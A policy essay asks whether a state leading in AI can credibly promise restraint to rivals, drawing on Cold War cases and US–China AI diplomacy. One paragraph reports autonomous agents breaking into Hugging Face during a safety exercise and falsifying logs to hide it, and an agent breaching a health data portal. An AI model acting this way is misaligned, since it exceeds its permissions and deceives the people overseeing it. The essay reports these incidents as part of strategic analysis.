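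The two sides disagreed about who should go first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme early on, while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage. Even then, American scientists would have known how to make more. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons, destroy all stocks within three months of the ban's taking effect, and work out controls afterwards.

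Each government wanted to keep its own insurance until the other had given up its own. Suppose that completed international control was worth 5 to the Soviet Union compared with building its own bomb, and that opening up and then seeing the plan collapse would cost it 20. If q is the chance of collapse, the Soviet Union should accept Baruch's order only if

5(1 − q) > 20q

which means that q must be below 20%. The United States faced a similar risk under Gromyko's order, since it would have destroyed its bombs before it could find out whether anyone else was making them.

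The Soviet Union abstained when the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on the Baruch Plan at the end of 1946. The plan was never adopted, and Soviet scientists tested a bomb in August 1949. The plan's failure may be weak evidence that the order of its steps mattered, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and might have refused any plan that left him without a bomb.

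The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to start a preventive war, although some officials wanted to. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea became widespread in the armed forces after 1945. Its supporters were often cryptic because preventive war violated a strong American ideal of never striking first. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman supplied the city by air. He also sent bombers to Britain of the type that had attacked Hiroshima, though these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

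Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) shows that preventive-war thinking continued in Washington well after the American nuclear monopoly ended, as officials watched their advantage shrink. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned him. The United States then had nearly 300 bombs, while the Soviet Union could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling bombs into harbours. Moral objections therefore seem to have helped restrain the United States. But planners had also warned that bombing might not win the war, so we can't tell how long those objections would have prevailed if a plan had promised a quick and easy victory.

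Forty years later, Ronald Reagan offered this record as evidence of American good faith. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 records that he told Gorbachev the United States had once been the only nuclear power and could have dictated to the whole world, but had offered to give up its bombs instead. Gorbachev responded by asking to move to his next question.

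Reagan tried again the following morning, saying that the United States had proposed eliminating nuclear weapons nineteen times while it had a monopoly on them, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). Gorbachev did not address the monopoly and responded instead about Reagan's speeches against communism. Soviet leaders had never regarded the Baruch Plan as generous, and in 1946 the United States had lacked the means to dictate to them easily.

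### The ABM Treaty, 1972–2002

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was meant to preserve that ability by limiting missile defences. Each side promised restraint by agreeing to remain vulnerable to retaliation. Without such limits, a defence could protect an attacker from a weakened response. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and one side strikes first and destroys 900 of the other's. A defence that can stop 100 warheads would have been nearly useless against the full 1,000, but it can stop all the warheads the victim has left.

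The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 agreement reduced this to one site each. The treaty also banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air or in space. The American lead was small and mostly technological. Each side could use satellites to watch for the large radars that a national defence needs, so it could expect some years of warning if the other began to build such a defence.

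Both countries tested the treaty's limits. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one, and in 1989 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation. The Reagan administration wanted to test space-based defences, and from 1985 it argued that the treaty allowed tests of technologies that had not existed in 1972. This argument became known as the broad interpretation.

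Its opponents in Congress held to the narrow interpretation, and the dispute affected test planning. In the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* from 1987, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complains that the narrow interpretation requires him to plan for a test interceptor to miss. Secretary of State George Shultz asks what would happen if they planned a miss and hit the target, and Reagan wonders whether they would have to say "whoops".

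Weinberger evidently hated the treaty, but he still planned the tests to comply with it because he had little choice. Max Kampelman, one of the arms negotiators, told the meeting that senators from both parties claimed to have the votes to cut the programme's funding and to bar tests that went beyond the narrow interpretation. The president wanted to loosen a promise to a foreign rival, but Congress could refuse to fund the tests. It could do this because the tests were expensive, public and planned years in advance.

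Neither superpower had wholly accepted its vulnerability. Officials on both sides doubted that it would last and kept looking for new weapons or strategies to escape it. The treaty may also have survived so long mainly because defences worked badly. The United States finished its one permitted missile-defence site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev said the treaty came about partly because the leaders of the time had recognised that an effective defence was impossible.

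President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lawfully. It allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. He gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the United States needed defences against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. The Soviet Union had been gone for ten years, and Russia was far weaker than it had been. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after it took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement to reduce nuclear weapons. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defence.

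The ABM Treaty lasted a decade longer than the balance of power that produced it, which is longer than a strict reading of Fearon's logic might suggest. But Russia could take the American exit calmly because it still had thousands of warheads, and the planned defences could stop only a handful.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defences, 1986

Reagan thought it was uncivilised to keep the peace by threatening to kill millions of people. In 1983 he began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that aimed to make ballistic missiles useless. Soviet leaders feared that the United States might strike first and use the defence to stop their retaliation. The programme was nowhere near able to do that. Its first chief scientist recalls in the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that it had few if any technical accomplishments by 1986.

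At Reykjavik, Reagan responded to the Soviet fear by telling Gorbachev that the United States would immediately sign a treaty to share the benefits of strategic defence in conjunction with the elimination of ballistic missiles. He argued that the United States would keep this promise out of self-interest, because the technology would not be a threat if every country had it.

Gorbachev said he could not take Reagan's offer to share the technology seriously. The United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories, he said, and handing over its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". He was judging the offer by how the Americans had behaved when much less was at stake. Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev said he didn't think the president knew what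 the project contained.

The American files suggest that Gorbachev had a point. Before the summit, officials had studied an adviser's proposal for joint American and Soviet control of defences in space. Poindexter told Reagan in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* that the idea was unsuitable, because the Soviet Union might learn how to get round the defence or secretly disable it. Any method of sharing had to show credibly that the United States was not seeking superiority, but it also had to fit the existing policy on technology transfer, the same policy that stopped the Soviet Union from buying the milk factories.

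In early 1987, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Shultz reminded his colleagues that the United States had offered to share the benefits of SDI, not the technology. He also mentioned a July 1986 offer not to deploy defences for seven years, which Weinberger said had "entailed no real cost to the SDI program". Gorbachev had already reached much the same view. In a September 1986 letter published by the National Security Archive, he complained that work to destroy the ABM Treaty would continue throughout the waiting period, and called this a bypass route to military superiority.

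Reagan was probably sincere. At the 1987 meeting, with no Soviet officials present, he kept returning to the idea of sharing. He suggested an international defence against anyone's missiles, with an international group to monitor the work. Weinberger asked whether the United States would wait for Soviet agreement. "Hell no!" said Reagan. His adviser Paul Nitze objected that the Soviet Union would try to fill the monitoring group with people it could influence. Soviet diplomats had raised a similar objection to Baruch's authority, which they expected the United States and its friends to control.

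The Reykjavik summit broke down over limits on SDI testing. By the last session, the leaders were discussing eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years, and Reagan had agreed not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty during that time. Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory. In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), he explains that otherwise the United States would test in space while the Soviet Union destroyed its missiles, and would be ready to deploy a defence when the ten years ended. The Soviet Union would thus have been weakest when it most needed the United States to keep its word.

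Reagan said he had promised the American people not to give up SDI and that critics at home would accuse him of surrender. He asked Gorbachev to accept the American wording as a personal favour. Gorbachev replied that his own colleagues would call him an irresponsible fool if he agreed. Reagan's audience costs held him to the weapons programme and made it harder for him to reassure his rival.

Disbelief may not have been Gorbachev's only reason for refusing. He told Reagan that SDI did not worry the Soviet Union militarily, because it would find a different and cheaper answer. If he meant this, he may have been more concerned to avoid the expense of a new arms race, or to show his allies that he had got something for his concessions. Politburo notes from 30 October, about two weeks after the summit, show that he had largely accepted Reagan's terms for SDI research, according to the National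 Security Archive. But the chance for a deal had passed, and the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken Reagan.

Reagan's officials also doubted that he could deliver the rest of the bargain. James Graham Wilson, who compiled the official volume of American documents on the subject, recounts in *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* (2025) that the Joint Chiefs concluded the country could give up ballistic missiles by 1996 without increasing risk or without increasing cost, but not both. The army estimated that it alone would need $180 billion to speed up its modernisation.

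In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished their countries' land-based medium-range missiles and let inspectors check that each side destroyed them. Nobody tested Reagan's promise to share missile defences with the Soviet Union, because the United States never built the planned system.

### Assurances about NATO, 1990

When the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, the Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany. It also had legal rights over Germany's future as one of the four victors of the Second World War. But its economy was failing and its allies were deserting it. The West wanted a united Germany in NATO and was growing stronger relative to Moscow each month.

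On 9 February 1990 James Baker, the US Secretary of State, asked Gorbachev whether he would rather see a united Germany outside NATO or one tied to NATO, with an assurance that NATO's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" eastward. Gorbachev said that any extension of NATO's zone would be unacceptable, and Baker agreed. Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, gave a similar assurance the next day. Within weeks the American government dropped this language and proposed a special military status for East German territory. The treaty on German unity signed in September allowed the whole country to belong to NATO, but kept foreign troops and nuclear weapons out of the former East Germany and capped the German armed forces at 370,000. It did not address whether Poland, Hungary or any other country further east could join NATO.

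Scholars disagree about what the February conversations amounted to. In *Deal or No Deal*, Shifrinson (2016) examines the claim, made by Russian leaders since the mid-1990s, that the United States promised NATO would not expand into eastern Europe. He concludes that there was an informal pledge. He argues that informal understandings matter in diplomacy and that Soviet leaders had good reason to rely on what American officials repeatedly told them.

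Mark Kramer denies that there was a pledge not to enlarge NATO. He argued in 2009 that the talks concerned only East Germany, and that nobody was negotiating about whether members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact might join NATO because the pact still existed. He and Shifrinson later debated the point in print (Kramer and Shifrinson (2017), in *NATO Enlargement*).

Mary Elise Sarotte takes a middle position in her book *Not One Inch* (2021). She argues that Western leaders raised the possibility of limiting NATO's future, so Russian complaints have some basis. But the United States soon backed away from the idea, and Gorbachev failed to get it in writing before he gave up his leverage. He then accepted several billion marks from West Germany and a treaty that let NATO extend beyond its Cold War line. In a 2014 interview, Gorbachev said both that nobody had discussed NATO expansion in those years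 and that the later enlargement violated the spirit of the assurances he had received.

The evidence fits Sarotte's account best. Baker's words are too clear for Russian leaders to have invented the whole story, but the September treaty that Gorbachev finally agreed to contains no promise about eastern Europe. The dispute also shows how much a spoken assurance can leave open. Baker and Gorbachev did not settle which territory they meant, how long the assurance would last or whether it depended on a later agreement.

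Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and more countries followed. They had strong reasons to join, chiefly fear that Russia would dominate them again, but enlargement also needed American leaders' support. Russian leaders came to see enlargement as a way of entrenching Western dominance, though it fell far short of exploitation.

In *NATO Non-expansion and German Reunification* (Maass and Shifrinson 2017), Richard Maass finds substantial evidence that the United States offered not to expand NATO, but he warns against confusing this historical question with causal and moral ones. Even if the United States broke its word, this may not be what turned Russia against the West, and it would not justify invading Ukraine.

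The written limits have lasted much better. NATO has not permanently based foreign combat forces in eastern Germany. Russia protested in 2024 when Germany opened a naval headquarters in Rostock with officers from several allied countries, and the two governments argued over whether the text of the treaty covered it.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Size of the lead | What the restraint rested on | Did the rival accept? | What happened |
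|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty, 1922 | Large in industry, moderate at sea | Limits on ships and bases | Yes | Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A monopoly of very few bombs | A plan on paper, with American disarmament last | No | The Soviet Union built a bomb |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Small | Limits on interceptors and radars | Yes | The United States left in 2002 |
| Offer to share, 1986 | Possible but unproven | Words and an offer of a treaty | No | Nobody built the defence |
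| NATO, 1990 | Growing quickly | Words on eastern Europe, paper on eastern Germany | Yes, though the terms are disputed | NATO expanded, and the written limits held |

Limits on capability worked best. The naval and ABM treaties restricted things the other side could count, and they took effect before anyone had to rely on the leading state's goodwill. The Baruch Plan and the offer to share would both have required the Soviet Union to accept a large risk first and trust the Americans to do their part later. Gorbachev took a similar risk in 1990, and Russians have complained about the result ever since.

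The size of the lead might also explain this pattern. The leading state signed both treaties that limited capability when its rival had a strong fleet or a secure nuclear force and so could survive being cheated. It also gave up things it could not easily use or did not much want to pay for. We can't tell from these cases whether such limits reassure rivals or whether leading states agree to them only when their lead isn't worth much.

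Both treaties also allowed withdrawal. Japan had to give two years' notice and the United States six months', which was enough warning for a rival that already had ships or missiles of its own. Six months' notice would be of little use to a rival that needed ten years to catch up.

None of the five leads was a decisive military advantage. The atomic monopoly came closest, but even then American planners doubted they could win a war quickly. The United States attacked none of these rivals, which is encouraging but is only weak evidence of how a state with a decisive advantage would behave.

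Five chosen cases also cannot show how often restraint succeeds. All five are American, famous and well documented, and historians study them partly because of how they turned out. A different list could include much worse outcomes. In 149 BC, for example, Carthage handed over its weapons after Rome promised that it could keep its freedom and its land. The Romans then ordered the Carthaginians to abandon their city, and destroyed it three years later.

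## What does AI change about the promise?

Carthage could see that Rome was stronger, but when a government fears a rival's artificial intelligence, both sides may be unable to tell whether the rival will be able to dominate in two years, in twenty or never.

### From better software to a stronger army

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes how a lead in AI could become a decisive military advantage. A state's companies first build AI systems that can do AI research without people. Each generation of AI then designs the next, a process the paper calls an intelligence recursion. This happens so quickly that a lead of a few months grows into sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The state then has superhuman AI scientists and engineers to design missile defences, drones and cyberweapons.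 It could invent and field each new weapon before anybody else could respond, which would matter more than any single weapon. Eventually, the state might be able to destroy its rivals without fearing their nuclear weapons.

Michael Mazarr, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, doubts that events will move so smoothly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making, for example, are too complicated for extra intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories to make products, which could take years. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one state can impose its will on the rest.

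Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that states can't base their security on the hope that those companies are wrong. That is a good reason for a government to prepare. But a recursion would speed up software research, and many of the delays Mazarr has in mind come later, in laboratories and factories.

The last step, defeating a nuclear-armed rival, may be the hardest. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Fearon thinks AI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence, according to the editors' summary. The attacker can never rehearse the actual attack, and the defender can build decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside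 networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

Some invented numbers show how demanding the task is. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is still 95%. If the attacker's defences also stop 90% of the weapons the rival launches, the chance that at least one gets through is about 26%. To reduce that to 1%, the attacker would need about a 99.97% chance of destroying each weapon. In reality, the outcomes would be linked, because a breakthrough in tracking submarines could expose many weapons at once and good decoys could save many.

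If Fearon is right, a rival with well-protected nuclear forces doesn't need a promise that the leading state won't invade or destroy it. It would still want promises about coercion and entrenchment, because a threat of nuclear retaliation is hard to believe in a quarrel over trade or a disputed reef. Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself. A government could also run such a campaign, and the victim might never prove who was responsible.

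### How far ahead is the United States?

President Trump said in November 2026 that the United States was leading in AI "by a lot" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also thinks the United States is ahead, but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney estimated in 2025 that the two countries' AI capabilities were probably only months apart.

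The gap in hardware seems larger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending American export controls, so he had a reason to make China's position sound weak. The most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which is not Nvidia's best chip.

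Chinese companies have had ways around the controls. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an earlier forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The article adds that the American government is now going after both sources. How long the lead lasts therefore depends partly on how well the United States enforces the controls.

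None of this amounts to a decisive military advantage, because a lead of months in software, with an uncertain path to better weapons, does not weaken China's nuclear forces. But a promise of restraint has to work before the advantage arrives, and McGuire's point affects how long the promise has to last. A temporary promise would no longer be enough if the chip controls convinced China that it could never catch up.

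Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Asia Times (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. State media would be inclined to say that anyway, but if the Chinese government believed it, it would have little reason to start a preventive war.

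### What is harder to promise than fewer battleships

In 1922 American and Japanese officials could check the naval treaty by counting ships. An AI programme also has large physical parts. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the biggest data centres are too large and give off too much heat for a state to put them underground easily. But someone looking from outside can't tell how capable the software is, or whether it is designing medicines or missiles.

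Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, see this mixture of uses as the main obstacle to arms control for AI. The civilian and military versions often work identically, so inspectors would have to examine a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. It is also hard for a leading state to find a concession like Gorbachev's withdrawal of river-crossing units, which were useful mainly for an attack, because nobody can remove only the aggressive uses of a general-purpose AI model.

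Private companies also build most AI systems, so a government that promises restraint is making commitments about technology it didn't create and may not fully understand. Its rival will listen to the companies too. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that a temporary lead might become "a durable advantage" because AI systems can help make smarter ones. A foreign government could reasonably take this as a better guide to American plans than a diplomat's speech.

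AI systems might break a promise that everyone in government meant to keep. VOA reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026 and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If agents like these got into a Chinese military network, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked them, and American officials might know no more than the Chinese did.

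Hendrycks and Khoja worry about a worse outcome, in which a state loses control of a superintelligence. They think even a state's allies would be gravely concerned if it started an intelligence recursion. A promise of restraint does not calm this fear, because it covers the leading state's intentions and not its ability to control what it has built, so a rival that fully trusted American intentions might still want to stop an American project.

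Speed is a further difficulty. The AI researcher David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. In Powell's model, peace breaks down when too much power shifts between one chance to act and the next. Suppose a rival needs three months to notice a change and decide what to do. It would have eight chances to bargain or object during a two-year shift, but none during a six-week shift, so it would have to decide before the six-week shift began. Slow shifts aren't safe either, as the earlier example of power rising in steps showed, but they give rivals time to test a promise.

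The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter for the same volume that a faster and more open race might be safer than a slower one. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before advanced AI arrives, when governments can only guess at each other's progress. Miles Brundage argues in another chapter that speed is itself the danger, because competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness. If a faster race made governments and companies more secretive, as seems likely, rivals would have less time and no better information.

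### Fear of an advantage that doesn't exist

Even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, a war could still start. Karl Mueller, also in the RAND collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. A government could attack because it thought its rival was about to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible.

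Suppose American engineers know that their lead has only a 2% chance of becoming decisive, while Chinese leaders put the chance at 50%. Both think the United States would exploit a decisive advantage 40% of the time. If exploitation would do China 100 units of harm, its real expected loss from waiting is 0.8 units, but its leaders think it is 20, so they would choose a war that did China 10 units of harm.

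The United States could try to correct the mistake by showing that its AI can't do what China fears. It would have to reveal the limits of its weapons, which armed forces hate to do, and contradict companies that attract investors by sounding close to a breakthrough. China might also suspect a trick, because a state that was about to dominate would say the same thing. China may find it easier to gain confidence by protecting its own nuclear forces. A promise of restraint is still useful, since lowering the 40% to below 20% would prevent the war even if Chinese leaders kept overestimating American technology.

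### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would not wait to find out whether a rival's promise was sincere. They expected a state to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, perhaps by corrupting the project's software and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They hoped that no state would attempt to gain dominance, since none could expect to succeed.

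Hendrycks and Khoja defend the idea partly by dismissing the alternative. They write that American assurances that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes would not comfort Russia. They offer little argument for this, but the examples of Libya and Iran make it easy to believe.

They recommend that states say which activities would provoke them, above all a fully automated recursion, and respond in stages so that no state goes straight to bombing. They also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that others think they are preparing a bid for dominance. They consider the threat practical because security at most AI laboratories is lax and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

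Mazarr and two RAND colleagues disagree with nearly all of this. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They add that intelligence would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, and that nobody can say at what point an AI programme becomes intolerable. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also prevent the attack. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near paranoia.

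Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They also deny that a deterrent needs a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no one seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be.

The numbers from the signalling game help show why both sides have a point. In that game, war lowered the rival's payoff by 10 and removed the danger of exploitation, which would have lowered it by 100. Suppose the rival can also choose sabotage, which lowers its payoff by 2 and prevents the leading state's dominance 60% of the time.

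| Rival's estimate of the chance of exploitation | Expected loss from waiting | From sabotage | From war | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 2.8 | 10 | Wait |
| 8% | 8 | 5.2 | 10 | Sabotage |
| 15% | 15 | 8 | 10 | Sabotage |
| 30% | 30 | 14 | 10 | War |

At 15%, the rival commits sabotage instead of going to war, which is an improvement, but at 8% it commits sabotage instead of leaving the leading state alone. If sabotage were so likely to start a war that its cost rose from 2 to 7, the rival would never choose it. Mazarr's doubts about non-nuclear attacks suggest the true cost may be high, at least for physical attacks. A quiet cyberattack that slows down a training run might have a much lower cost, but it would probably achieve less.

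Ideally, the threat would make the leading state slow down before anyone carried it out. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that halting an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it no reason to halt. If sabotage would leave the leading state no worse off than complying, no threat can satisfy the inequality used earlier for threats, however certain it is to be carried out.

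Hendrycks and Khoja would have the rival demand less, threatening sabotage only over especially dangerous methods such as a recursion and letting the rest of the programme continue. Suppose the leading state would lose 30 units of value from giving up those methods and 100 from sabotage. It should then comply if refusing raises the probability of sabotage by more than 30 percentage points. The strategy was meant to replace promises of restraint, but it works only if the leading state believes the weaker state's promise to leave its data centres alone once it complies.

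Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But in that case, as in Debs and Monteiro's argument, the stronger state made the threats. MAIM relies on threats from the weaker state, which become less believable as the gap in power widens.

### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr would replace the threats with a plan he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would each formally commit not to pre-empt the other's AI progress. The United States would make its commitment official doctrine and be more open about its military posture. It would also use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that it didn't seem to want to subjugate anyone. It would gather better intelligence on foreign AI programmes and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind.

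The most important part of the plan is resilience. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, protect its power grids and hospitals against AI-enabled attacks, and keep many different ways to retaliate. He argues that a secure second-strike capability kept the peace in the Cold War, and that MAIM is mistaken to base stability on the first strike instead.

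He admits that the pledges would not be enough by themselves, because the two countries trust each other too little. The pledges also don't quite give a weaker state the promise it most needs. A pledge not to pre-empt mainly restrains whichever state is falling behind, since that state has the motive to attack. The United States would therefore gain a good deal from a Chinese pledge of this kind and give up much less by making its own. China worries about what happens after the United States wins the race, and only the promise to use new capabilities with restraint addresses that.

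A Chinese pledge would have the same weakness, because China would be most tempted to break it just when it feared that an American breakthrough was close. Resilience helps here only if China has it. Mazarr lists measures the United States should take to protect itself, but taking them all while China remained exposed would make China more frightened. For the plan to reassure China, the United States would have to accept that China's defences and means of retaliation should also be hard to defeat.

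Concealment causes a further problem, because Mazarr wants the two countries to be more open with each other while hiding parts of their AI infrastructure. They could perhaps do both by disclosing their policies but not their locations. Hendrycks and Khoja would take heavy protection as a sign of belligerence, especially if the state was also refusing to negotiate. Neither view is obviously right, because hardening a data centre protects it whether its owner fears a nervous rival or is planning something terrible.

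Mueller's chapter puts these options into a wider scheme, in which a state can discourage an attack on its AI programme by making the attack likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, or offering rewards such as shared technology. Retaliation is difficult when nobody can prove who was behind a cyberattack or sabotage. Sharing would reduce the rival's fear of being left behind, though Reagan's offer on missile defence shows how sceptical a rival may be of such an offer.

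### Keeping the race even, or stopping it

If neither state gets far ahead, neither has to promise much. Mazarr wishes for "AI equivalence", and Hendrycks and Khoja describe the threat of sabotage as a way to keep some balance of power. Keeping a balance is also Chadefaux's remedy, in which a state stops its own rise before that rise provokes a war. This conflicts with the American policy of staying ahead. A balance in AI may also be hard to recognise when one country leads in chips and the other is good at applying the technology.

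Vaynman and Volpe suggest a narrower approach, in which leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" to set standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Companies would join to avoid losing access to valuable markets. A rival might then be able to see how much of another country's AI was meant for war, if the standards worked and governments didn't quietly use the civilian systems instead. The standards wouldn't limit how strong anyone became.

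A halt would go furthest, because a state that never builds a superintelligence has no such advantage to exploit. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A halt would also address the fear of losing control of AI, which promises of restraint cannot. But Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a dependable way to detect and stop violations. If the United States halted and China secretly continued, China would gain the advantage and the United States would need a promise of restraint from China.

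### Does a promise of restraint give up useful leverage?

Hendrycks and Khoja give the strongest reason for the United States to withhold promises. They argue that states won't rush to accept inspections without a powerful motive. Fear of sabotage is one such motive. If the United States pledged never to interfere with a Chinese AI project, China might see less reason to agree to limits on dangerous research, and the United States would have to either let a reckless project continue or break its word.

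How much this matters depends on what the United States promises. A promise not to use a decisive advantage to destroy or subjugate China would give up very little leverage that an American government could justify using. The United States could still use export controls, keep its alliances and threaten to respond to an attack. The promise might even strengthen American threats, because, as Schelling argued, threats depend on such assurances.

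An unconditional pledge not to pre-empt is a larger concession, though how much the United States would give up depends on who is right about sabotage. If Mazarr is right that the threat was never believable, it would give up almost nothing, but if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, it would give up its best tool for stopping a dangerous project abroad. A conditional pledge, which would lapse if the other side began a fully automated recursion, would keep some of that leverage. But a government looking for an excuse to pre-empt could exaggerate the evidence that a recursion had begun, so both sides would need to agree in advance what counted as one and how to detect it.

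### What Washington and Beijing have said and done

In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their countries should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). During the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced plans for a protocol on AI safety. He said the two countries could talk because the United States was in the lead, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Chinese officials might have concluded that the talks would last only as long as the lead did.

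US and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of wider trade negotiations, according to the Chinese state media report *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese government said in November.

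News reports from that month don't make clear whether the exchange happened as planned. Bessent told an American audience in November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before their release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The incident channel also needs more work. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

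A working channel would let American officials tell China quickly that a runaway agent was an accident. That would address a real danger, but China would learn nothing from it about what the United States would do with a decisive advantage.

The nearest thing to a military promise came after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account said only that the two countries should guard against AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military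 AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

The idea extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It could prevent a war that neither leader wanted, but it doesn't restrain a leader who wants one, because a president could personally order a first strike planned by AI without breaking the promise.

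Other American statements suggest less restraint. Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen summit that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent said of the race that "we must stay ahead", according to Frudd. In September Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. None of these statements threatened China, and a country can want to lead without wanting to dominate. Still, Trump's remark gives China a reason to fear losing the race.

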